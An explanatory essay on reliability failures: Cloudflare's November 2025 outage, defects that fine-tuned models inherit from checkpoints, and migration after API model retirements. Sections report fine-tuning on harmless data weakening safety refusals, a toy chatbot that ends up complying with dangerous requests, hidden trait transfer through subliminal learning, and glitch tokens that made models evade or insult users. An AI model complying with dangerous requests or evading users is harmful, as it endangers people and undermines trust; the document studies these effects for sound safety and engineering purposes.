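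In another of the 2026 changes, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages, after weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop that the earlier tests had missed. They withdrew the line four days after its release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to that prompt, and to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

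## Cloudflare in November 2025 and the oversized input file of a bot detector

On 18 November 2025, an oversized file made Cloudflare's newer servers return error pages, which everyone noticed. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), chief executive Matthew Prince called the outage the company's worst since 2019. The same file made older servers give every visitor the same wrong score, which was much harder to see. Anthropic's monitors also missed Claude's degraded answers, which looked enough like normal ones to be counted as successes.

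### From a permission to an error page

A request to a website that uses Cloudflare first reaches Cloudflare's proxy, a program that applies the website owner's security settings before passing the request on. One module of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot rather than a person. A configuration file lists the model's inputs, called features, which are individual traits of the request. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

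The program that built the list queried a group of ClickHouse database servers for the name and type of every column in the table `http_requests_features`, and each row of the result became a feature. The servers store data in tables in a database called `r0`, and users normally read it through matching tables in a second database, `default`.

At 11.05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the details of the tables in `r0`. Users already had implicit access to these tables. The engineers made it explicit as part of a plan to run each query under the user's own account, where limits could stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The change also made the program's query return the columns in `r0`. If the table had three columns called `country`, `headers` and `speed`, the query would have returned six rows instead of three, with each name appearing twice.

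To save time, the Bot Management module reserved memory for its features in advance and accepted no more than 200, a limit the bad file exceeded. The newer version of the proxy checked the number and got an error, but the code then called `unwrap` on the result. In the programming language Rust, a function that might fail can return either a value or an error. `unwrap` takes the value, but if there is an error instead, it stops that part of the program. The visitor then received a page reporting a failure inside Cloudflare's network.

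Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, so doubling them would give only about 120. The file would exceed the limit of 200 only if each feature appeared more than three times on average. Prince writes that the rows "more than" doubled but does not explain the gap between 120 and more than 200. An engineer who expected the file to double could therefore have checked the limit and reasonably concluded that the change was safe.

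The errors spread to other Cloudflare products that relied on the proxy. Workers KV, a data storage service, returned many errors. Access controls entry to companies' internal applications, and most people who tried to log in through it could not. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, failed to load. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own login page, so most customers could not log in to the dashboard to change their settings.

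### A query that worked while one database was visible

The query filtered by table name but not by database, so it relied on the account running it being able to see only one table named `http_requests_features`. While that held, adding a filter for the `default` database would not have changed the result, so no test of the query could have revealed that the filter was missing. After the change, ClickHouse still answered the query correctly, but the result included columns that had previously been omitted, and the program depended on their omission.

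Adding the condition `database = 'default'` would have made the query independent of the permissions. Removing repeated rows would also have worked, as long as both copies of each column had the same name and type. The engineers changing the permissions would have had a harder time finding the problem, because they would have needed to know about every program that relied on the shorter reply.

On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter called twoodfin saw a larger problem in taking such an important list from a description of the database at all. This is a good objection, because a model needs the features it was trained on, whatever columns are in a table that day. If engineers store the list with the model, a program can compare each new file with the stored list and reject any file with extra, missing or repeated names.

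### Why the file went out unchecked

Programmers usually check data from customers carefully, because a stranger can send anything. This file came from Cloudflare's own program and had always been the same size, and the limit of 200 was more than three times what the module used. These were understandable reasons to trust the file, but they concerned its past contents and its author's intentions, and a new database permission could change the file regardless of either. Prince's first remedy was to check files that Cloudflare generates as strictly as users' input.

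The proxy checked the number of features, but its code did not handle a file that failed the check. Prince does not explain why the programmer wrote it this way. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) warns against assuming that the programmer was sloppy, and defends explicit limits because they tend to produce better error messages than machine or operating system limits do. The error message in this case mentioned the `unwrap` call but not the file or the 200-feature limit.

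Cloudflare also distributed the file much faster than it does software. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), new software goes first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and the company can reverse the release automatically if something goes wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds, much as Google's blank quota policy had in June.

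Prince defends the speed because attackers change their tactics quickly. But in the discussion with gucci-on-fleek, the commenter gizmo686 pointed out that trying to load the file on a test machine would have caught the fault, and that a few minutes is plenty of time to do so. The argument is convincing for this outage because the newer proxy failed as soon as it read the file, although a test machine with only the older proxy would have shown no error.

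### An outage that came and went

Engineers were introducing the new permissions gradually across the database servers. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a server that had the new permissions. The network failed when it received a bad file and recovered when it received a good one.

Let p be the share of database servers with the new permissions. If each query picks a server at random, the chance of a bad file is p, and the chance that a file differs from the previous one is 2p(1 − p). With half the servers changed, consecutive files would differ 50 per cent of the time, so the network would switch between working and failing every ten minutes on average. As p approaches 1, the switching stops and the failure becomes permanent, as it did at Cloudflare.

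One database server's reply went to the whole network, so making the change gradually did not limit the damage to a few servers. Changing a tenth of the database servers would have put all the proxies at risk a tenth of the time.

The repeated recoveries, which Prince describes as very unusual for an internal error, led the team to suspect an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced huge floods of traffic from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, so it looked as if someone was attacking both. Prince added in a Hacker News reply that the errors first appeared in London, so the team wrongly suspected traffic from WARP, a Cloudflare connection service, and turned WARP off there. Surfing Complexity observes that experienced operators often diagnose a problem by recognising its pattern, which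 works badly when a new fault resembles a recent attack.

An automated test detected the problem at 11.31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They first tried to repair Workers KV, and were not confident that the Bot Management file was responsible until 13.37. Cloudflare might have found the cause sooner if each file had had an identifying number and each error report had included it, because engineers could then have seen that the errors occurred only with certain files.

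The outage continued after engineers found the file. Prince told gucci-on-fleek that Cloudflare had no ready way to put a good file into the distribution queue, and that it then had to restart programs on many machines to clear the bad one. *Code Orange* adds that security systems kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed. Engineers stopped new files at 14.24 and had an earlier version in place everywhere by 14.30. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the dashboard until about 15.30, and the last services recovered at 17.06.

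The main failure therefore lasted about three hours. Prince gives two start times, 11.20 and 11.28, and the monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) recorded errors from about 11.30. *Code Orange* gives a duration of about 2 hours 10 minutes without stating which period it counts.

### What a score of zero does

Cloudflare was moving customers from its older proxy, FL, to the newer one, FL2, and both proxies received the bad file. FL2 returned errors, while FL kept passing requests on but gave every one a bot score of zero.

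Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines a scale from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. A score of 0 means that Cloudflare did not calculate one. A person who read "not computed" would know to ignore it, but a customer's rule compares the 0 with other numbers and finds it lower than the score of the most obvious bot. Google's quota system similarly mistakenly treated a 0 from a monitor as a real measurement.

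Suppose the railway firm's ticket website receives 1,000 requests. People send 700, which score 30 or more. Bots send the other 300, of which 100 score exactly 1 and 200 score between 2 and 29. The effect of the outage depends on how the firm wrote its rule:

| Firm's rule | With normal scores | With every score at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Block scores below 30 | Blocks 300 bots | Blocks all 1,000 requests, including 700 from people |
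| Block scores below 2 | Blocks 100 bots | Blocks all 1,000 requests |
| Block scores equal to 1 | Blocks 100 bots | Blocks nothing |
| No rule about scores | Blocks nothing | Blocks nothing |

On a scale from 1 to 99, a rule that blocks scores "below 2" does the same thing as one that blocks scores "equal to 1", so a programmer could choose either without thinking about it. But if the score is zero, the first rule blocks every visitor and the second lets all bots through.

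An edition of Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* from before the outage recommended the first rule for websites that people visit in a browser. The rule exempts verified bots such as search engines' crawlers, so if the exemption still worked that day, crawlers could have read the railway firm's website while its passengers could not. The Cloudflare guide from April 2026 still suggests blocking scores below 30 on such pages. Its general rules, however, block only a score of exactly 1 and give an extra test to scores above 1 and below 30, so neither would stop a score of zero.

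### Stopping or continuing with a wrong value

Continuing with bot scores of zero probably harmed fewer websites than stopping. On the older proxy, customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing. Cloudflare's engineers moved Workers KV and Access to an earlier version of the proxy at 13.05, before they had identified the cause. The earlier version had the same fault, but with smaller effects.

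For a customer that blocked low scores, though, the zeros could be worse than an error page. The railway firm would see a sudden rise in blocked bots, which might look like a successful defence against an attack. Its passengers would know only that they had been blocked. The error page showed that the fault was Cloudflare's, which gucci-on-fleek appreciated as a visitor, and error counts set off alarms within minutes. To detect the zeros as quickly, Cloudflare would have needed an alarm for the share of requests without a score.

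Cloudflare could have avoided both outcomes by using the good file it had from a few minutes earlier. *Code Orange* concludes that, with sensible defaults, the worst loss would have been the model's latest adjustments. Bots can eventually adapt to an old file, but they are unlikely to gain much in three hours. The newer proxy stopped a vital service because of a fault in a less important one, much as Ariane 5's guidance unit shut down over a value that was not needed in flight.

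Another commenter on Hacker News suggested running with part of the new file and alerting an engineer. This is risky because that part could leave out some features. The query sorted its results by name, so if each of 60 features appeared four times, the first 200 rows would contain only the first 50 features. The model might still produce scores between 1 and 99, and nobody would have an obvious reason to doubt them.

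If no good file exists, the railway firm would probably want to keep its timetable open to everyone, including bots, but might prefer to close a page that criminals use to test stolen cards. After its December outage, Cloudflare planned to let customers choose between staying open and closing for some services. Closing everything is also less secure than it seems, because customers may look for a way around the protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

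### What Cloudflare changed

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work it considered necessary to prevent a repeat. A program that cannot read a new configuration file should now keep using the old one. If there is no old one, the bot detector should let traffic through. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages and reverses it automatically if servers start to fail. Cloudflare also set up emergency access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

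Cloudflare's new coding rules ban `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and require services to check that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. AI reviewers check every proposed change for violations. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the faulty code before release. That is plausible for the `unwrap` call, which is easy to find by searching, but less certain for the query, because a reviewer would have had to realise that the missing database name mattered when only one database was visible.

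Releasing the file in stages works well against a file that crashes the proxy, but each new file needs its own trial, because the success of one file doesn't show that the next is safe. Counting crashes would miss a file that loads normally but produces wrong scores. Engineers can catch such a file by running the same recorded requests with the old and new files and comparing the scores. In the railway example, the share of requests scoring below 30 would rise from 30 to 100 per cent.

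## Defects that fine-tuned models inherit from their checkpoints

An inherited defect is a fault in a checkpoint that is still present in a model fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning starts with all of the checkpoint's weights, including those behind mistakes that nobody has noticed. Cloudflare's engineers ended their outage by restoring an earlier file, but faults in a model's weights are harder to remove because nobody can identify the weights that cause them.

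### Why fine-tuning leaves some faults untouched

Suppose the railway firm fine-tunes a checkpoint to read signals from a camera in the cab. To keep the arithmetic small, imagine that the model is a single linear layer. Its input x contains two numbers, one for a red light and one for a yellow sticker on the signal post. The layer multiplies x by a table of weights W to get a "go" score and a "stop" score, and the train follows the higher one. The checkpoint comes with these weights:

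| | Red light | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 4 |
| Stop | 2 | 0 |

The 4 is a defect. During its original training, the model learned to associate stickers with "go".

The firm fine-tunes the model on pictures of red lights without stickers, so x is always (1, 0). The model gives the scores (1, 2), and the firm wants (0, 3). The error signal δ is the difference, (1, −1). Each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights as follows:

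W → W − η δxᵀ

Here η sets the size of the step, and δxᵀ is a table in which each entry is one number from δ multiplied by one from x. The second number in x is 0, so the second column of δxᵀ is 0 as well, and the sticker weights stay as they were. With η = 0.5, the scores develop like this:

| Picture | Checkpoint (go, stop) | After one step | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
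| Red light and sticker | 5, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 | 4, 3 |

The model now handles every picture in the firm's collection perfectly and still drives through a red light with a sticker on the post.

The same holds for any direction v with xᵀv = 0 for every training input x. After one step, the layer's response to v is Wv − ηδ(xᵀv), which equals Wv. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument for a simple classifier with fewer training examples than numbers in each input, where such directions must exist. For example, a thousand pictures described by 4,096 numbers each leave at least 3,096 independent directions of this kind.

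The result is exact only for one layer trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including weights the data don't affect. At 1 per cent a step, the sticker's 4 would fall to about 1.5 after 100 steps, though developers normally use much weaker decay. Many training programs also scale the step for each weight separately, which can produce changes along v. In a network with several layers, a red light and a sticker may activate some of the same neurons, so training on one affects the response to the other. Real data also rarely lack a direction completely. If each picture contained a trace of sticker, 0.1 instead of 0, the sticker weights would change a tenth as fast as the red-light weights. The derivation explains why a defect can survive, but how often this happens has to be measured experimentally.

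### Planted and natural biases in image models

Salman and colleagues tested this by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training an image model on the result. They then fine-tuned the model on other collections that did not contain the square. To measure how much the square still affected the model, they added it to pictures the fine-tuned model had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

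The square misled the fine-tuned models on all the new tasks. The effect was stronger when Salman and colleagues retrained only the last layer than when they retrained every layer. It appeared even when only a small share of the original pictures had the square, and adding the square to more pictures did not consistently strengthen the effect.

They then tried to remove the bias by adding the square to new training pictures at random, so that it no longer predicted anything. This worked when all layers could change, but part of the bias remained when only the last layer was retrained, presumably because the frozen layers still detected the square and passed that signal to the last layer. In the railway example, the equivalent remedy is to add pictures of red lights with stickers, which would change the sticker weights.

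The main experiments all used one network design, ResNet-18. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues report that the other designs they tried were more resistant to planted bias under full fine-tuning, when every layer can change. How much of the bias survives therefore depends on the model.

More natural biases survived too. In one experiment, the original training pictures showed people beside dogs but never beside cats. After fine-tuning on 485 cats and 485 dogs without any people, the model was still highly sensitive to people in a picture. In another, most of the men in the original data were old and most of the women were young. The resulting model still tended to classify men as old after fine-tuning on more balanced data. (The main text describes the new data as half men and half women, while the appendix gives 20 per cent men for what seems to be the same result.)

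Fine-tuned models can inherit biases that experimenters did not plant. An ordinary ImageNet model associates a chain-like pattern with its "chain-link fence" class. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes cover animals and vehicles but not fences. When they laid a chain pattern over the test pictures, the model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected, so the weakness came from the ImageNet checkpoint.

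### What "half the weaknesses survive" measures

The claim that about half of some weaknesses survive fine-tuning comes from *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). They used the public checkpoint to build adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. They then gave these inputs to models fine-tuned from that checkpoint. A fine-tuned model's "defect inheritance rate" is the share of these inputs it got wrong.

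The rate was 52.58 and 58.01 per cent for two ways of altering pictures, and 64.86 and 94.73 per cent for two ways of altering text. Deliberately planted faults can also survive fine-tuning.

These figures are error rates on inputs chosen to be difficult. They don't measure the share of a checkpoint's faults that its descendants inherit, because nobody has a complete list of the faults. A model trained from scratch would also fail on some of these inputs. If it failed on 15 per cent, for example, inheritance would account for only about 38 of the 52.58 percentage points.

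ReMoS is also a tool for reducing these errors. It runs the new task's data through the checkpoint and records how often each neuron is active. It then resets large weights that connect neurons that are seldom active on the new task, and fine-tunes the rest as usual. This fits the derivation, because fine-tuning is least likely to correct weights that the new data rarely use. For adversarial pictures, the tool cut the inheritance rate by 63 to 78 per cent and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent. For text, it cut the rate by 40 per cent and reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent. Training image models from scratch removed at least as much of the weakness, but reduced accuracy by 42 per cent because the new datasets were small.

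Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, compared ReMoS with their own tool, SeaM. SeaM searches for a small set of weights that still solves the new task and discards the others. The results are averages over five collections of pictures:

| Method | ResNet-18: accuracy | ResNet-18: inheritance rate | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: inheritance rate |
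|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| ReMoS | 74% | 40% | 82% | 19% |
| SeaM | 79% | 19% | 84% | 14% |

SeaM gave up only one point of accuracy. It removed about half the weights, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for ReMoS.

ReMoS did worse here than in its original test, with an inheritance rate on ResNet-18 of 40 per cent instead of 15. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and which they had left out. When they added it, the rate was 20 per cent for ReMoS and 12 per cent for SeaM. The rate for ordinary fine-tuning, which removes no weights, also fell from 79 to 44 per cent. Inheritance therefore depends on the training method as well as the checkpoint. The evidence for SeaM comes only from image models, and the text models in the ReMoS study were small by current standards.

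### Biases in language models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each model's own instruction data and the other's, to separate the influence of the checkpoint from that of the fine-tuning data. They ran each combination three times with different random settings, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality".

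Models with the same checkpoint resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are more alike. Grouping by checkpoint scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. All three scores are low, so the checkpoint explains only part of the pattern. The two models differ in both design and original training data, and the swap cannot separate the effects of these differences. A second comparison, with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, gave the same ranking.

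The checkpoints showed little bias before fine-tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1 measuring how far a model's beliefs about the world sway its judgement of a logical argument, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the models with swapped data were still biased in the same direction as the original fine-tuned model from their checkpoint, so something in the checkpoint influenced the result, even though a test of its answers would have found almost no bias.

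In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, through its published training stages. They asked it to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and counted an answer as a bias if the model gave it more than 65 per cent of the time. They called the bias "deep" if the answer persisted when they put the question in different everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and "shallow" if it did not.

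Before fine-tuning, the model had a deep bias on 9.8 per cent of the questions and a shallow one on 8.0 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, raised these figures to 10.8 and 25.0 per cent, and by the last stage they were 12.6 and 38.9 per cent. Most of the deep bias was therefore present from the start, while later training added most of the shallow bias. In support of this, 62.3 per cent of the fine-tuned model's most persistent biases favoured the same answer as the checkpoint, compared with 20.7 per cent of the least persistent.

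Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones, but their figures support this only in part. When they trained the model further on 60 questions with many different valid answers, deep bias fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3. But shallow bias was more than twice as common to begin with, so in relative terms the two fell by nearly the same amount, 42 and 41 per cent. Their other remedy, a system prompt that encourages variety, showed a clearer difference, removing 15 per cent of the deep bias and 23 per cent of the shallow.

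Developers who adapt a model only by prompting it don't change its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that a model's biases before and after prompting were closely related. For gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation was at least 0.94. Popular prompts for reducing bias did not work consistently.

### Vocabulary that the model never learned

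A fine-tuned model normally keeps its checkpoint's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer before training the model, often from different text, so its vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found that certain tokens made OpenAI's models behave strangely. When users asked the models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, the models evaded the request, insulted the user or said an unrelated word. Commenters on the post traced the token to a Reddit user who belonged to a group that counts upwards together, one number per comment. The name probably occurred often enough in the tokenizer's data to get its own token, and OpenAI probably then filtered those comments out of the training data, so the models had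 little training on that token.

The derivation above fits this case unusually well. A model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and mathematically its input is a long row of zeros with a single 1 in the token's position. If a token never occurs, its position is always 0, so plain gradient descent leaves its numbers at their random starting values. Later layers then receive a random signal. Fine-tuning on text without the token doesn't change this either. (GPT-2 is a partial exception because it uses the same numbers to predict the next token, so training does adjust them.)

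According to Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up post, all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models shared one vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-J, from a different organisation, also used the GPT-2 tokenizer. The odd answers also passed from one model to its descendants. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably said "distribute" when asked to repeat the token, while text-davinci-002 said "disperse". Their common ancestor, code-davinci-002, often said both.

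OpenAI appeared to have fixed ChatGPT by mid-February 2023, but the general problem remains. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo developed a way to detect poorly trained tokens automatically and found them in many models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three code-writing models. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most of the poorly trained tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts, which programs seldom contain. In StarCoder2, 44 per cent of such tokens came from variable names.

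*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking them to repeat, spell and count the letters of every token in their vocabularies. It found that 17.17 per cent of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B were faulty. These figures are high partly because a token counted as faulty if the model failed any one of the tasks, and many models are bad at counting letters even in ordinary words. Some failures do affect normal use, however. When asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, one model described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when the name was written with a space in the middle.

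Deleting the rule that creates a faulty token gives the model smaller and more familiar pieces, but it can also break good tokens, because the tokenizer builds long tokens from shorter ones. Without "rastructure", for example, it can no longer assemble "Infrastructure". On Llama, deleting such rules fixed 36.82 per cent of the faulty tokens but broke 9.73 per cent of the good ones. Since good tokens were nearly five times as common, the overall share of faulty tokens rose from 17.17 to 18.91 per cent. GlitchPatch keeps the rules and replaces faulty tokens after the tokenizer has finished. It fixed an average of 85.10 per cent of the faulty tokens in ten models and broke none of the good ones. The best replacement differs between models, so a developer who fine-tunes one would be wise to test the replacements again.

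A reused tokenizer can also make a model more expensive to use in some languages, because it splits their text into more tokens. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted the tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With the newest commercial tokenizer in the comparison, released in 2024, the Amharic text needed 6.8 times as many tokens as the English. Câmara runs a company that sells an alternative, but anyone can repeat the count with public tools. Fine-tuning on Amharic may improve the model's answers, but the same text will still take as many tokens unless the developer replaces the tokenizer and retrains the input layer.

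### Traits that pass through a model's outputs

Developers often fine-tune one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that the student can pick up traits of the teacher that do not appear in the text. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

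The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different checkpoints. An invented example shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose a model's number output is 3u and its owl score is u, where u is a single weight. The teacher and student both start with u = 2. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its u to 2.5, which also raises its number output from 6 to 7.5. If the student learns to output 7.5 by adjusting u, its u also becomes 2.5 and its owl score rises, although no training example mentioned owls. In a student from another checkpoint, the owl score might be −u, so the same training would lower it from −2 to −2.5.

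The sticker defect survived because it had its own weights, which the training data did not use, while the owl preference spreads because it shares a weight with the numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the student starts from the teacher's original weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. Real training takes many larger steps, so the proof makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size.

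Later work offers competing explanations. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur et al., 2025) suggests that some tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) finds that the transfer does not need such entanglement. It attributes the transfer mainly to a few points in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Leaving the tokens at those points out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

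These results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely in a varied collection of data than in the original experiment. But reading the data would not reveal it, because the lists contain nothing about owls. A developer can avoid it more reliably by choosing a teacher built from a different checkpoint, which requires knowing the checkpoint each model came from.

### How harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

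Fine-tuning can leave a defect in place and still damage behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. Suppose the railway firm also has a chatbot, again with a single linear layer. One input is 1 for every request, and the other is 1 only if the request is dangerous. The chatbot complies or declines, whichever has the higher score:

| | Any request | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1 | −2 |
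| Decline | 0 | 1 |

For a harmless request, the scores are 1 for complying and 0 for declining. For a dangerous one, the columns add up to −1 for complying and 1 for declining, so the chatbot declines. The firm then fine-tunes it on harmless questions about timetables until the score for complying reaches 4, which changes only the first column. A dangerous request now scores 4 − 2 = 2 for complying and still 1 for declining, so the chatbot complies.

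Like the sticker column, the danger column did not change. But the refusal depended on the balance between the two columns, and training on harmless requests upset that balance. The sticker defect was strong enough to survive a similar shift. The outcomes might have been reversed with a weaker defect and a stronger refusal, so fine-tuning has no general tendency to keep bad behaviour and discard good. In practice, however, developers usually fine-tune on requests they want the model to answer. Such data teach the model to comply and seldom contain the unusual inputs that would expose an old defect.

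The best-known measurements come from the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced this increase but did not eliminate it. Both models are now old, and these rates are no guide to how current models behave.

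*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that models lost much of their resistance to misleading hints during supervised fine-tuning. When given such a hint with questions they could answer correctly, the models followed it in 5.3 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent afterwards. Part of the change may be a side effect of learning to pay attention to what users write, which also makes a chat model useful.

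Models built from a checkpoint can therefore have defects that the checkpoint's tests did not reveal. OLMo's belief bias hardly showed until after fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model may comply with requests that its checkpoint refused. Developers can repeat the checkpoint's tests on the fine-tuned model and add inputs that their own data lack, such as a red light with a sticker. Moving to a newer checkpoint may remove a known defect, but it also has drawbacks.

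Testing one fine-tuned model may not show how the next will behave. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning, changing only the random settings, some biases were near zero in one run and much stronger in another. A firm that retrains its signal reader every month on the same pictures would still need to test each version before putting it in a cab.

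## What happens when the model under an application is replaced

A firm that fine-tunes its own copy of a checkpoint can decide when to move to a newer one. A firm that calls a model over an API has less choice, because the provider decides which model a name refers to and how long the name works. Providers replace models on purpose and usually announce it, but unplanned faults in their servers can also change an application's behaviour, as Claude's users found in 2025.

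### Moved aliases and retired snapshots

OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released the alias on 28 May 2026 and updated it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An application that used the alias from the start therefore ran on four versions in less than five months without any change to its own code. OpenAI offers the alias for trying out improvements and recommends other models for finished products.

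A pinned snapshot protects an application from such changes until the provider retires the snapshot. A commercial model runs on the provider's computers, so requests for it normally fail from the shutdown date, whereas a company can keep an old program library on its own computers for years.

Providers promise different periods of notice before they retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It may also make exceptions for safety and compliance. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date for its generally available Gemini models.

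OpenAI has not always given its minimum six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its list gives no reason.

The recommended replacement may not last long either. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI suggested "gpt-5.1-chat-latest" when it shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, then shut down the replacement in July.

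A company between the developer and the provider can also turn a fixed model name into an alias for another model. The automation platform Make told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that it would send requests for several retired GPT-4 models to GPT-4.1. Their workflows would keep running, but the menu might still show the old name, in which case checking it would not reveal that a different model was in use.

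### How many developers migrate late

Kim searched the code-hosting site GitHub for commits (recorded code changes) that mentioned moving away from a retired model or service. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned a model or service that had already shut down.

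Of those 3,933 commits, 72 per cent came after the shutdown date. But the search had also picked up commits that mentioned a model without migrating. Two people read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that 62 per cent were migrations. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raised the estimated share of migrations made after the shutdown date to 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

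Kim's summary says these late migrations came "after the application had started failing", which overstates the evidence. The readers classed 40 per cent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45 per cent were planned changes with no mention of a breakage, and 14 per cent only tidied up lists of models. Since 82 per cent of genuine migrations were late, this suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs. The true share may be higher, because programmers don't always describe the problem they are fixing.

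Only 9 per cent of the late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 55 per cent within three months. Some of these applications were probably not in use. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience also helped little. Among 85 repositories that went through at least two model retirements, 73 per cent of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

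The study covers only public code, and a company with paying customers may follow its provider's announcements more closely. Abandoned projects hardly appear in it, which would make the share of late migrations look too small. Other features of the search would make that share look too large. One search term was "model_not_found", an error that a program may receive once a model has gone. Kim also excluded commits made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so a team that had moved to a better model a year earlier does not count as having migrated in time. The 82 per cent is a share only of the migrations that left a recognisable trace, and the share of all applications that are unprepared for a retirement remains unknown.

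### How much longer notice helps

Developers migrated earlier when they had more notice, though the pattern is uneven:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
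| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim fitted a statistical model in which the odds of a late migration fall by roughly three-quarters each time the notice period grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Doubling the notice would cut the odds by about 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the odds are 9 to 1. With 120 days' notice, the odds would be about 3.5 to 1, which means about 78 per cent of migrations would be late.

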